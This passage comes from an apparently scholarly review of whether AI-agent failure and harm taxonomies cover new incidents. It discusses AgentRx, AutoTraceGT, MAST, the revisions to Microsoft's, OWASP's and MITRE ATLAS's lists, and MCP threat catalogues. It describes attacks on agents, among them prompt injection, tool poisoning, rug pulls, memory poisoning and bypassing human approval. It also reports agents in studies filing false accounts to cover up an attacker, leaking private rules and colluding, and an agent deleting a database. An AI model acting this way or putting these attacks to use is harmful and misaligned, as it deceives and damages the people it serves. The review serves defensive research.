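Even the 40% figure does not measure how often incidents needed a new category, because one article can carry several labels. If each article had at most five, the new labels could come from anywhere between 1,926 articles (28%) and all 6,893. Repeated coverage also affects the count, since ten articles about the same lawsuit add at least ten labels.

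The gap is still large, probably because the list and the articles had different purposes. Published frameworks mostly advise organisations on managing risk, while news articles also cover lawsuits, bans and companies that deny blame. Denial isn't really a way to reduce risk, so the category for it widens the list's scope more than it fills a gap. Lambros and Wilson's 36% came from a similar mismatch.

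### The results side by side

The shares below are not directly comparable because some count incidents and others count labels or categories. The judges also had different incentives. Researchers extending another team's list have more to publish if they find new categories, while those checking their own list would probably prefer to find none.

| Scheme tested | New cases | Share needing new categories | Who judged |
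|---|---|---|---|
| Human–agent interaction failures, by Wang and colleagues | 23 incidents that the search had missed | 0 of 23 | The scheme's authors |
| OWASP's agentic list, applied by Kumar and colleagues | 451 records within its scope | 0 of 451, with 36 other records ruled out of scope | A curator using written rules, then a reviewer who saw the labels |
| Two earlier harm lists, merged by Li and colleagues | 499 generative-AI incidents | One new harm in a final list of 41, and one new category | Two of the researchers |
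| The resulting list of generative-AI harms, extended by La Malfa and colleagues | 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 incidents and 11 failure cases | Not reported; 12 top-level categories became 15 | A language model for the scenarios, people for the rest |
| A codebook from 185 papers, extended by Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 reports about coding agents | No rate, because coders added codes as they worked | Three annotators, including the first author |
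| OWASP's list for language-model applications, tested by Lambros and Wilson | 6,639 AI incidents | 36% fitted no category, largely because of scope | Three language models |
| MIT's list of responses to AI risks, extended in *When AI Fails, What Works?* | Responses in 6,893 news articles | 40% of labels | A language model, with spot checks by the researchers |

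## Do agent trajectories show failures that expert-made lists miss?

Researchers who read agent trajectories find failures that expert-made lists lack, but most of these failures harm no one. A trajectory contains the user's request and every message, tool call and tool output that followed, whether or not anything went wrong, whereas reporters writing about an agent usually start from the damage and work backwards.

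In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed trajectories step by step. In one of them, a team of agents had to extract data from a PDF of a paper. The web-browsing agent couldn't download the file, so the coordinating agent gave the job to a file-reading agent. That agent saved the file in one place, then tried to open it at an address that didn't exist, and the team never recovered. Without the trajectory, an observer would know only that the team had failed to answer the question, and might blame the web-browsing agent. Earlier human annotators did blame it. Small errors like this are common. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 trajectories from Magentic-One, the system in this example.

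### Failure gaps and harm gaps

The PDF error only wasted computing time. A failure list sorts the reasons agents don't complete their tasks, while a harm list sorts damage or the ways it comes about, so a gap in one need not be a gap in the other. For example, Barke and colleagues have a category for tools whose servers can't be reached. A list of consequences doesn't need that category, but if an unreachable server delays a patient's treatment, the list needs one for the delay. Barke and colleagues also have a category for agents blocked by a safety policy or a login page, so a block counts as a failure even when it protects somebody.

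Harm can also occur when the task succeeds. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated dispute between a supplier and a client over poor service. The two sides' agents filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about what caused the problem. *AgentAtlas* (2026) warns that an agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe path. Researchers who collect only failed trajectories, as Barke and colleagues did, will miss these cases.

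Trajectories are also incomplete, because they rarely show what happened to people afterwards, and one agent's record may not be enough to explain its behaviour. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, a legal agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent had it and the legal agent had never asked for it. Distinguishing a mistake like this from deliberate deception requires the logs of the whole environment.

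### A list that a language model builds from trajectories

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system that automates grounded theory for trajectories using several language-model agents. One agent reads a single trajectory and gives each episode a short code, with the step numbers and a quotation as evidence. Another groups the codes from a batch of 30 trajectories into categories. A codebook manager then compares each proposed category with the existing ones, and can add it, merge it into an existing one, split a category, or flag a doubtful case. The system repeats this with fresh batches until it finds little that is new.

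The manager's instructions favour merging. Lu and colleagues trace the effect on "edit application errors", a category for coding agents whose edits fail or break the code. It grew from nine supporting codes to 84 by the tenth version of the codebook, as the manager merged ten more proposals into it and extended its definition twice. When Lu and colleagues gave adding and merging equal weight, the share of additions barely changed, so the preference for merging doesn't explain why additions tail off. But the codebook ended with 26 categories instead of 20, so the preference does shorten the list.

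AutoTraceGT stops when additions stay below a threshold of 0.2 for two rounds in a row, but the paper defines this threshold in two ways. The algorithm applies it to the number of additions, so a run would stop only after two rounds with none. The appendix applies it to the share of the manager's decisions that are additions. Only the appendix's definition fits the results, because the final share in 12 runs on software-engineering trajectories had a median of 0.056 and a maximum of 0.167, and the algorithm's definition would have required it to be zero.

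The threshold of 0.2 allows almost one new category in every five decisions. For example, a run could stop after two rounds that each made 12 decisions and added two categories. Splits can also create categories, but the rule doesn't count them. Lu and colleagues chose 0.2 because it was the smallest value at which every dataset finished within a reasonable computing budget. With a threshold of 0.1, one of their models needed seven more batches on average, or about 210 more trajectories. "Saturated" here means that new categories have become less frequent, and more could easily follow.

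How much such a run misses depends on how detailed the labels are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this on 3,211 failed trajectories. Random samples of 50 recovered every broad category but only 81% of the 26 finest labels. Samples of 200 recovered 92%, and even samples of 2,000 missed a rare label in some trials. With GPT-5-mini, AutoTraceGT finished its codebooks for three large datasets after three to six batches, or roughly 90 to 180 trajectories, so it could well have missed rare failures.

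### How the categories compare with expert lists

Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's categories with expert-made lists for three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). ALFWorld simulates household chores, GAIA contains research questions for a general assistant, and WebShop simulates an online shop. The expert lists come from the research behind *AgentDebug*, which classifies failures by the part of the agent involved: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations.

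| Benchmark | Failed trajectories | Expert categories | AutoTraceGT categories | Expert categories recovered | AutoTraceGT categories without an expert counterpart | The same, counted in a later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 100 | 15 | 20 | 75% | 40% | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| GAIA | 50 | 11 | 17 | 74% | 37% | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| WebShop | 50 | 10 | 13 | 91% | 11% | 2 of 13 (15%) |

Lu and colleagues call the recovered share recall. They also report precision, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share without a counterpart. They give no formula for either, but recall is presumably the share of expert categories that match at least one AutoTraceGT category, and precision the share of AutoTraceGT categories that match at least one expert category. The percentages don't fit the number of categories, however. WebShop's recall of 90.9% is ten out of eleven, but its expert list has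 ten categories, and no whole number out of 17 gives GAIA's precision of 63.2%. The audit counts are safer to use because they refer to actual categories. In the audit, 17 of 50 categories (34%) were outside the expert lists.

Two of these comparisons are also open to doubt because AutoTraceGT may not have met its stopping rule of two quiet rounds in a row. GAIA and WebShop supplied 50 trajectories each, enough for one batch of 30 and one of 20. The codebook starts empty, so the first round must consist almost entirely of additions. That leaves only one round that could be quiet, so AutoTraceGT couldn't have met the rule on these benchmarks unless Lu and colleagues used smaller batches.

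AutoTraceGT's lists have gaps too, missing about a quarter of the expert categories on ALFWorld and GAIA. On GAIA, they covered the experts' written explanations for only 58% of the trajectories. Repeated rounds did help, since the same model recovered only 55% to 64% of the expert categories when it read as many trajectories as would fit in one prompt and produced its categories in a single pass.

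### Three categories the experts lacked

Lu and colleagues give one example of a missing category for each benchmark. The ALFWorld example is "noncompliant inaction", where the agent takes no permitted action although the task requires one. The expert list had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but both apply only when the agent tries to do something.

The GAIA example, "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", covers agents that announce a new plan but then carry on as before. The expert list assigns each failure to one part of the agent. The announcement belongs to planning and the missing follow-through to action, so neither label describes the contradiction between them.

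On WebShop, some agents switched rapidly between paging through results and starting again, without learning anything from the pages they saw. Lu and colleagues call this "mode oscillation without synthesis". The experts would have put it under "inefficient plan", along with other kinds of inefficiency that need different remedies.

Only the GAIA example clearly shows a fault in how the expert list is organised. The WebShop category subdivides an existing one, so a coder testing the expert list would record it as a fit. None of the three is a harm in itself. If an agent promised to stop deleting files and then kept deleting them, the result would be data loss, which a list of consequences should already include. A list of mechanisms might still need a category for the broken promise.

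*ProbeAgent* (2026) found a similar difference in detail on a larger scale when it compared a fixed list of categories with groups formed from descriptions of individual failures. The 264 failures in one fixed category, "incomplete", fell into 163 different groups. The fixed list covered all 264, but a developer who read only the label would not know what to repair.

### When a model both finds and judges the categories

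AutoTraceGT used language models both to find its categories and to decide which ones were new. It used GPT-5-mini to write the codebooks for the comparison and GPT-5 to judge the matches. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share ways of describing failures that human experts don't use.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the categories depend on the model by running AutoTraceGT with four models on three larger datasets, three times for each combination. Codebooks from repeat runs of the same combination had an average similarity in meaning of 0.92 out of 1, even though each run used different trajectories. The median for codebooks from different combinations was 0.79. Codebooks from different models also overlapped more when the models used the same dataset than when they used different ones. The categories are therefore unlikely to be mostly one model's inventions.

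These tests provide less evidence about completeness, because the similarity score compares the average meaning of whole codebooks. The codebook with 26 categories scored 0.96 against the one with 20, so a run can lack several categories and still score as nearly identical. All four models also belong to the GPT family. When Lu and colleagues tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the software-engineering trajectories, its codebooks had a median of only 11 categories. They acknowledge that one outside model on one dataset can't rule out biases that all leading models share.

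The judge, GPT-5, was evidently too strict in matching categories. Two graduate students labelled 100 pairs of categories, half of which GPT-5 had called matches. On the 87 pairs where the students agreed with each other, they overturned seven of its 50 non-matches (14%) but only one of its matches. If a category has only one true counterpart in the expert lists, one wrong rejection is enough to make it look new. Some of the 17 unmatched categories therefore probably appear in those lists under other names.

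The students also reviewed those 17 categories. They considered none spurious and agreed that 14 describe failures. For each of the other three, at least one student considered the behaviour harmless. This is good evidence that the categories are real, although the students could see the system's notes. The students were not asked whether the expert lists lacked these categories, so 14 of 50 (28%) is best read as a high estimate of the share of AutoTraceGT's categories that are genuine failures missing from the expert lists.

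A panel of judge models from different companies would be an improvement, but it wouldn't remove the need for people. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same answers and definitions of failure, and their detailed labels still differed.

### Testing expert lists on new trajectories

MAST lists 14 failure modes of multi-agent systems. Its developers derived the list by hand from more than 150 trajectories, then applied it to two further systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, and to two benchmarks they had not used before. Annotators reached agreement of 0.79 on this new material, so the definitions evidently work outside the original sample. But agreement doesn't measure coverage, and the developers don't claim the list covers every failure.

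Barke and colleagues come closer to measuring how often failures fall outside MAST's categories. They ran their diagnostic system on 1,022 trajectories from the MAST collection, and 7.6% (about 78) received a label with no MAST counterpart. The unmatched labels cover malformed tool calls, requests that no available tool can carry out, blocked access and unreachable services. MAST concentrates on how agent teams are designed, how they coordinate and how they check their work, so part of the gap is a difference in scope. The figure is also rough, because the best versions of the system chose the right category only 46–66% of the time on trajectories with human labels.

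They tested their nine categories more directly by freezing the definitions and coding 45 more trajectories. Their published percentages account for only 44 of these. If the remaining trajectory fitted no category, 2% of the trajectories would need a new one, with an upper bound of about 10% on that rate. If the discrepancy is a reporting error and all 45 fitted, the upper bound would be about 6%. This is a fair result for a short list, but some of its categories are broad. One covers both agents that do less than the plan requires and agents that do more. Ten of the 45 trajectories also came from a dataset that had supplied cases for building the list.

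*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) has a better design for detecting change over time, because its taxonomy was frozen before coders applied it to studies from July 2025 to September 2026. Twelve studies qualified, and they contained 69 failure records. Even if every record fit the taxonomy, the upper bound on the share of failures it misses would be about 4% with independent records, or about 22% if each study in effect counted as one case.

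Shorter lists leave out much more. For *PrefixGuard* (2026), AI reviewers applied five categories to 500 failed trajectories from four benchmarks. They found at least one of the five in 224 trajectories and only other problems in 129. The remaining 147 lacked enough evidence to assess. Of the 353 trajectories they could assess, 37% fell outside the list. That is 26% of all 500, but nobody knows whether the 147 fit the list.

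New kinds of interaction may test a taxonomy harder than more trajectories of a familiar kind. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three failures with MAST. Two fitted existing modes, but the third, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, was only close to one.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that work for different people or organisations, the situation in which Wang and colleagues had expected new failure modes. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs. In some runs, buyers' agents revealed private spending rules to sellers. In others, an agent received evidence identifying an attacker but filed a false account because its private instructions called for a cover-up. Some buyers' agents also broke a market's rules by colluding, but only when their instructions prompted them to. Shekkizhar and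 colleagues argue that earlier lists such as MAST overlook such problems because those lists are based on the assumption that agents cooperate.

These failures are much closer to harm than a badly planned shopping search, since a leaked spending limit can cost a buyer money. But they are more likely to require new categories in a list of mechanisms than in a list of consequences.

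## What has made the authors of published schemes revise them?

New products and attacks staged by researchers have prompted most of the documented revisions to agent harm schemes, while incidents that hurt someone have prompted relatively few. Four widely used schemes have a public version history: Microsoft's list of failure modes, OWASP's agentic lists, the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS and the MIT AI Risk Repository. The maintainers made each addition because they no longer thought the old list was good enough. But they weren't coding a fixed set of cases against a frozen list, so readers can learn from the revisions where a list fell short but not how often.

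### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft's first version listed 27 failure modes. Ten were new with agents (six for security, four for safety), and 17 were familiar from earlier AI systems (ten for security, seven for safety). Microsoft now describes that version as largely forward-looking. Bryan and colleagues interviewed outside developers, reviewed code and designs, and considered agents that nobody had built yet. But they also had some direct evidence. When Microsoft released the list in April 2025, it said the work had started with failures its testers found in the company's own agents.

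Version 2.0 came about a year later. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that plant instructions in what an AI system reads, dates the document to April 2026 and its announcement to 4 June. Microsoft gives four reasons for the update:

- OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, spread faster than security teams could respond, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
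- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the standard way to connect models to outside tools, and in 2025 its software accounted for 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.
- Computer-use agents, which operate a graphical screen as a person would, moved from research into real products.
- Microsoft's red team spent twelve months attacking deployed agents.

The table sorts the seven new categories by why version 1.0 lacked them.

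| New category | Closest category in version 1.0 | Microsoft's explanation | Type of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Tool compromise | Agents began to take tool descriptions, written in ordinary language, from outside registries | New surface |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Tool compromise | Version 1.0 came before MCP was standard | New surface |
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Cross-domain prompt injection | Version 1.0 had no dedicated coverage of agents that use graphical interfaces | New surface |
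| Goal hijacking | Agent compromise | Version 1.0 did not separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting its goal | Finer distinction |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Agent impersonation, incorrect permissions | A compromised agent can exaggerate its permissions to an agent that does not check them | Finer distinction |
| Session context contamination | Memory poisoning | Material introduced early in a session can bias later steps without triggering any safety control | Not anticipated |
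| Capability or architecture disclosure | None | A leak that mostly embarrasses a chatbot's owner can show an attacker how an agent works | Not anticipated |

Microsoft's explanations determine how the first four rows are classified. For the other three, Microsoft describes the danger but not why the first version lacked it, so their classification is a judgement. Microsoft reports that testing revealed failure modes nobody had anticipated, but doesn't name them. Session context contamination and capability disclosure are the most likely candidates, because both feature prominently in its account of what the testers found.

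A coder testing version 1.0 as written might have found far fewer than seven gaps. Bryan and colleagues defined cross-domain prompt injection to include instructions in any data source that an agent takes in. A screen is arguably a data source, so visual attacks would fit, although Microsoft sees no meaningful precedent for them in the first version. A generous coder could also have put goal hijacking under agent compromise, and both tool-related additions under tool compromise. Capability disclosure is the hardest to place, but it may have been outside the chosen scope, because version 1.0 left out most failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, and ordinary chatbots leak their instructions too.

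Testing also confirmed some of the original categories. Red teamers most consistently exploited human-in-the-loop bypass, in which an attacker evades or wears down the person who approves an agent's actions. Prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination. Microsoft says testing falsified other predictions, but it doesn't identify them in the announcement or mention removing any category. If all 27 original categories remain, version 2.0 has 34.

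Microsoft gives frequencies only in words, such as "very high", and does not state how many findings its testers examined, so readers cannot calculate how often a finding needed one of the seven new categories. Microsoft also included only the failure modes that a year of data made "compelling enough to include", so it may have left out rarer ones that also fit no existing category. It expects the list to keep growing as agents gain longer-lasting memory, create other agents and act in the physical world.

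The type of evidence also affected the revision. All seven additions describe attacks or disclosures that help attackers, which is what red teamers look for. None covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, as Replit's did, although *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found more incidents of that kind than attacks in 2026. Version 1.0 has categories for some of these incidents, but a year of red teaming was unlikely to show whether those categories were sufficient.

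### OWASP's two lists

OWASP published its first agentic list in February 2025. It contained 15 threats, T1 to T15, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). Version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), added two more in December. T16 covers the abuse of protocols such as MCP, and T17 covers supply chain compromise, in which developers build a harmful model, library or tool into an agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues called the new version a minor update that brought the list into line with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released at the same time.

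The supply chain addition evidently reflects a change in where OWASP thought the risk belonged more than the discovery of a new risk. Version 1.1 still contains the old explanation that supply chains need no new agentic threat because OWASP's separate list for language-model applications already covers them. A coder using both lists could have classified a poisoned software library before the revision.

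The Top 10 is more closely connected to particular cases. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe its entries as a response to what incidents had shown, and they name an example for six of the ten. They name none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, or the exploitation of human trust. At least one of the six examples, EchoLeak, counts as a demonstration under Kumar and colleagues' criteria.

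OWASP (2025) was still offering the December 2025 edition of the Top 10 in late November 2026. The lack of change is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a list capped at ten can add a category only by merging or dropping an old one. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that the deliberately narrow scope of OWASP's Top 10s prevents a comprehensive view of existing and emerging threats.

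A publisher may put new risks in a separate list instead of revising an existing one. When developers began to share "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, OWASP started an Agentic Skills Top 10. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes it as an incubator project, current as of April 2026. Someone who tracked only the main Top 10 would see no revision, even though OWASP had decided that skills needed up to ten categories of their own.

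### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and divides some techniques into sub-techniques. Because the entries are narrow, MITRE adds them often. Its spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, mostly about generative AI, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

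MITRE's first release to focus on agents came in September 2025. *Updates* (2025) lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, such as poisoning an agent's memory and stealing data through its tools. Fourteen came from a collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had already collected them in its own matrix of attacks, based on its research and other published work. In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The older technique was close enough to what agents do that MITRE could update it instead of replacing it.

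Incidents played a larger part in 2026. Zenity helped add five agent techniques to ATLAS in that year's first update. One, the misuse of an AI service's API, was inspired by SesameOp, a backdoor that hid its commands in traffic to OpenAI's Assistants API. Another, "AI Agent Clickbait", concerns web content that tricks browsing agents into harmful actions, and Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical company. A third, the destruction of data through an agent's tools, sounds like the Replit deletion. However, ATLAS catalogues attackers' actions, so an agent that deletes a database without an attacker's involvement is outside its scope.

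MITRE also responded to OpenClaw within weeks of its launch. On 9 February, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced an analysis of incidents involving the framework. An unofficial summary, *MITRE ATLAS*, reports seven new techniques, but warns that many of its ATLAS figures come from a security vendor and not directly from MITRE. That vendor's guide, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, reports that the catalogue grew from 66 techniques to 84 and from 33 case studies to 42 in the November 2025 release. MITRE's update page confirms the two starting figures.

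Cunningham and Dotter (May 2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a longer phase of work with companies had produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A case study in ATLAS need not be an incident. One that Vectra AI describes is about researchers who found a way past a malware detection product.

MITRE and Microsoft dealt with MCP differently. In the summer of 2026, Arpashree pointed out in *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* that ATLAS had no technique named after MCP, although MITRE had published a case study of a compromised MCP server in January. Coders therefore have to use broader techniques for agent tools. Microsoft gave the same attack surface its own category. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who treats each revision as evidence of a gap would record one in Microsoft's list and none in MITRE's.

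### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT repository grows when its maintainers add new frameworks, so its revisions follow the literature rather than incidents. It started with more than 700 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 subdomains, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025). MIT (2025) then planned quarterly updates for 2025, including changes to risk definitions based on the new frameworks. Version 4 appeared in December 2025. MIT's *Repository Update* (2025) reports nine more frameworks and about 200 new "risk categories", which are database entries, not subdomains. The current version of *The AI risk repository* (2024) counts 1,725 risks.

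While the database gained about 1,000 risks, the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24. The new subdomain covers multi-agent risks, which arise from interactions between AI systems. One source may have been a report on this subject, which the Cooperative AI Foundation introduces in *New Report*. The report divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination between agents with shared goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and undesirable cooperation, such as collusion in a market.

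Again, the number of new subdomains is not enough to calculate a new-category rate. The AI Incident Database's classifier still uses the earlier version of the taxonomy, so it has no multi-agent label.

### How often maintainers revise, and what prompts them

| Scheme | Versions | Time between versions | Additions | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's failure modes | April 2025; April 2026, announced in June | 12 to 14 months | 7 categories, on top of 27 | New products and a year of red teaming |
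| OWASP's threat list | February and December 2025 | 10 months | 2 threats, on top of 15 | Alignment with the new Top 10 |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | December 2025 | No new edition after more than 11 months | None | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025 | About 3 months on average, and monthly by May 2026 | 15 agent entries in September 2025, and at least 5 in early 2026 | Vendor research and some incidents |
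| MIT's domain taxonomy | Version 4 in December 2025 | Quarterly, as planned for 2025 | 1 subdomain, on top of 23 | New frameworks |

These intervals mostly reflect publishers' habits. MITRE moved to monthly releases to get updates out faster, not because attackers had begun inventing techniques three times as fast. Revision dates are also a poor guide to when a gap opened. MITRE and Microsoft both reacted to OpenClaw, but MITRE published its analysis in February and Microsoft announced its new version in June.

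The publishers' explanations allow a rough count of what led to 37 of the additions (27 from MITRE, seven from Microsoft, two from OWASP and one from MIT). Eight of them (22%) can be traced to incidents. These are the SesameOp technique and the seven from OpenClaw. Another 21 (57%), Microsoft's seven and Zenity's first 14, came mainly from people attacking agents to see what would happen. MIT's subdomain came from the literature, and the trigger for the other seven is unclear.

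These groups are not clearly separate. Microsoft also cited malicious plugins that were already in circulation, and some of the OpenClaw cases might be demonstrations under a strict definition. The count also depends on the unofficial figure for OpenClaw and leaves out most of MITRE's growth in November 2025, which Vectra AI does not explain case by case. Incidents would remain a minority even if all seven unclear additions had come from them.

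Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique in its catalogue as feasible (shown to work in research), demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or realised (used by an attacker in a real incident). Readers can use the grades to count how many techniques have appeared in real attacks, but not to determine why each was added, because a technique now graded "realised" may have entered the catalogue as a researcher's idea.

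The number of additions is an even less reliable measure of incompleteness than the number of revisions. One MIT subdomain can be as broad as dozens of ATLAS sub-techniques combined. Some additions also split or move material that a publisher had already covered, as do perhaps three of the nine categories that Microsoft and OWASP added: goal hijacking, inter-agent trust escalation and supply chain compromise in OWASP's threat list. The count also leaves out widened definitions.

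Microsoft and OWASP both added categories for supply chains and tool protocols within a few months of each other, but they were not working independently. Microsoft reports that Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, who both worked on its first list, served on OWASP's expert review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also name Michael Bargury as a board member. He is chief technology officer of Zenity, which supplied most of MITRE's first agent techniques. Bryan and colleagues listed OWASP's first threat list among the work that influenced theirs. When these schemes gain similar categories, it may be because the same few experts talked to each other as much as because they separately discovered the same gap.

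## Do computer use and tool protocols create new harms or new routes to old ones?

Computer use and tool protocols have mostly given agents new routes to familiar harms, such as lost money, leaked data and deleted files. Most lists written for these technologies classify mechanisms. For one tool protocol, researchers and security groups have published at least seven such lists, each with 10 to 49 entries. Mechanism lists tend to be more detailed than consequence lists, and a more detailed list is more likely to fail to cover new incidents, whether it classifies mechanisms or consequences.

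### What a screen exposes

In computer use, an agent operates a computer much as a person does. It receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, does so, and looks at the next screenshot. It can therefore work with almost any program, whereas earlier agents could call only the functions a developer had connected to them.

The agent also gets whatever access the user has. *TClone* (2026), which presents a system for copying live desktops, calls this "ambient authority". A typical desktop holds login cookies, access keys, private documents and connections to company services. In the paper's measurements, an ordinary machine exposed more than 100,000 files to an agent, while browser and coding tasks used a tiny fraction of them.

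Strangers can influence what appears on an agent's screen. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, points to deceptive overlays, interfaces that change while the agent is working, and unclear limits on what the user has authorised. Screenshots create a privacy risk even without an attacker. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) notes that they can capture more personal data than the task requires, such as a private message open beside a booking form.

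### What a tool protocol exposes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools. When the agent's application connects, the server sends it a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The application passes this text to the model, which chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns a result, which the application also passes to the model.

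*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with older web interfaces, where a developer decides in advance which function a program will call. With MCP, the model decides during the task, partly from text that the server's operator wrote. A malicious operator can therefore influence an agent without changing its code. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where such text can appear: the tool's description, the notes in its input specification, and its results. An operator can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, a trick known as a rug pull.

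### How MCP-38 arrived at 38 categories

In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) made the most explicit attempt to separate new MCP threats from old ones. They first divided the protocol into four surfaces: the user's approval dialogs, the client software, the messages and their transport, and the servers. For each surface, they asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust, and what would follow.

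They then checked each candidate threat against earlier MCP research, OWASP's lists for language-model applications and for agents, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. A candidate was "covered" if an existing framework fully described its mechanism, "partial" if a framework had a relevant category that wasn't specific enough to MCP, and "novel" if nothing described it adequately. They merged candidates with the same root cause and attack surface, and separated those that worked differently or needed different remedies.

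Shen and colleagues then kept only threats that someone had carried out, either in a laboratory or in real use. As evidence, they accepted vulnerability records, security advisories, researchers' demonstrations and reports of poisoned tools in public registries. The remaining 38 categories fall into five groups according to the kind of countermeasure they need.

Only partial and novel candidates received new numbers. The table of definitions gives a source and a short justification for each of the 38, but it doesn't mark which are partial and which are novel, so readers can't count each kind. The total also doesn't show how often the older lists fall short, because it leaves out the covered candidates. The older lists would have fallen short for half of all candidates if 38 were covered, but for only a tenth if 342 were.

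The rule for "partial" is also easy to meet. Any general category lacks MCP-specific precision, so nearly every threat described in terms of MCP could qualify. One of the 38 threats is direct prompt injection, where the user's own input contains the adversarial instructions. OWASP's list for language-model applications already has "Prompt Injection" as its first entry, so a coder testing that list would record a fit.

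Shen and colleagues' own crosswalk supports the same conclusion. It places all 38 categories under both OWASP lists, and 31 of them under exactly one category of the agentic list. In the accompanying text, they claim that three threats have no OWASP counterpart: rug pulls, metadata that biases a model towards a particular tool, and DNS rebinding, which redirects a trusted address to an attacker's machine. But their crosswalk places all three under supply chain vulnerabilities. They presumably mean that OWASP's category is too broad to be useful, which is a reasonable but different complaint. Kumar and colleagues likewise found an OWASP code for every record they considered in scope.

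In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) later tried the scheme on a known case in which hidden instructions in a public GitHub repository led an agent to take data from a private one. They gave an automated classifier a news article about the case, and it assigned two MCP-38 categories, indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration, both of which matched the experts' labels. A lookup table then converted these into two categories from each OWASP list.

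This tests the classifier more than the taxonomy, because the GitHub case had already served as evidence for building MCP-38. The result also weakens one argument for the new taxonomy. *MCP-38* cites the case as one that no single entry in an existing framework adequately describes, but the new taxonomy also needs two entries for it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper evaluation requires a larger set of labelled incidents.

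### Seven MCP lists with different ideas of what is new

The number of categories in an MCP list depends heavily on what its makers include and where they draw boundaries. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes six attacks that exploit general weaknesses of language models, such as jailbreaks. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by who can best stop them, to show which parts of the system lack defences. Shaikh and Montaruli cover only tool poisoning, but they separate classes whenever the root cause or point of entry differs. *MCPSecBench* (2025) is a set of security tests, and OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, is limited to ten entries. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) covers threats ranging from tool poisoning to ordinary network flaws.

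| List | Entries | Grouped by |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 10 risks | No further grouping |
| *MCPSecBench* | 17 attack types | Part of the system under attack (4) |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 25 classes of tool poisoning | Root cause and point of entry |
| Guo and colleagues | 31 attack types | How the attack reaches the agent (4) |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 34 threats | Security failure behind the threat (12) |
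| Shen and colleagues | 38 threat categories | Type of countermeasure (5) |
| Rostamzadeh and colleagues | 49 attacks | Layer responsible for defence (6) |

Adding these lists together would not give the total number of threats. Guo and colleagues complain that researchers use different names for much the same attack, such as "credential theft" and "token theft and account takeover".

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, provides the count that MCP-38 lacks. It classes seven of its 34 threats (21%) as specific to MCP, eight (24%) as familiar but changed or amplified by it, and the other 19 (56%) as conventional. The 21% may be too high, because the seven include identity spoofing and typosquatting (giving a malicious tool nearly the same name as a trusted one), which were both familiar problems on the web long before MCP.

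Shaikh and Montaruli call seven of their 25 classes (28%) fully novel and another four partially novel. They judged novelty partly against earlier work on MCP. For example, they don't count the rug pull as novel because they credit it to a 2025 paper about MCP, but a list from before MCP might well have lacked it. The 28% therefore describes what their paper added, and the share missing from pre-MCP lists could be higher.

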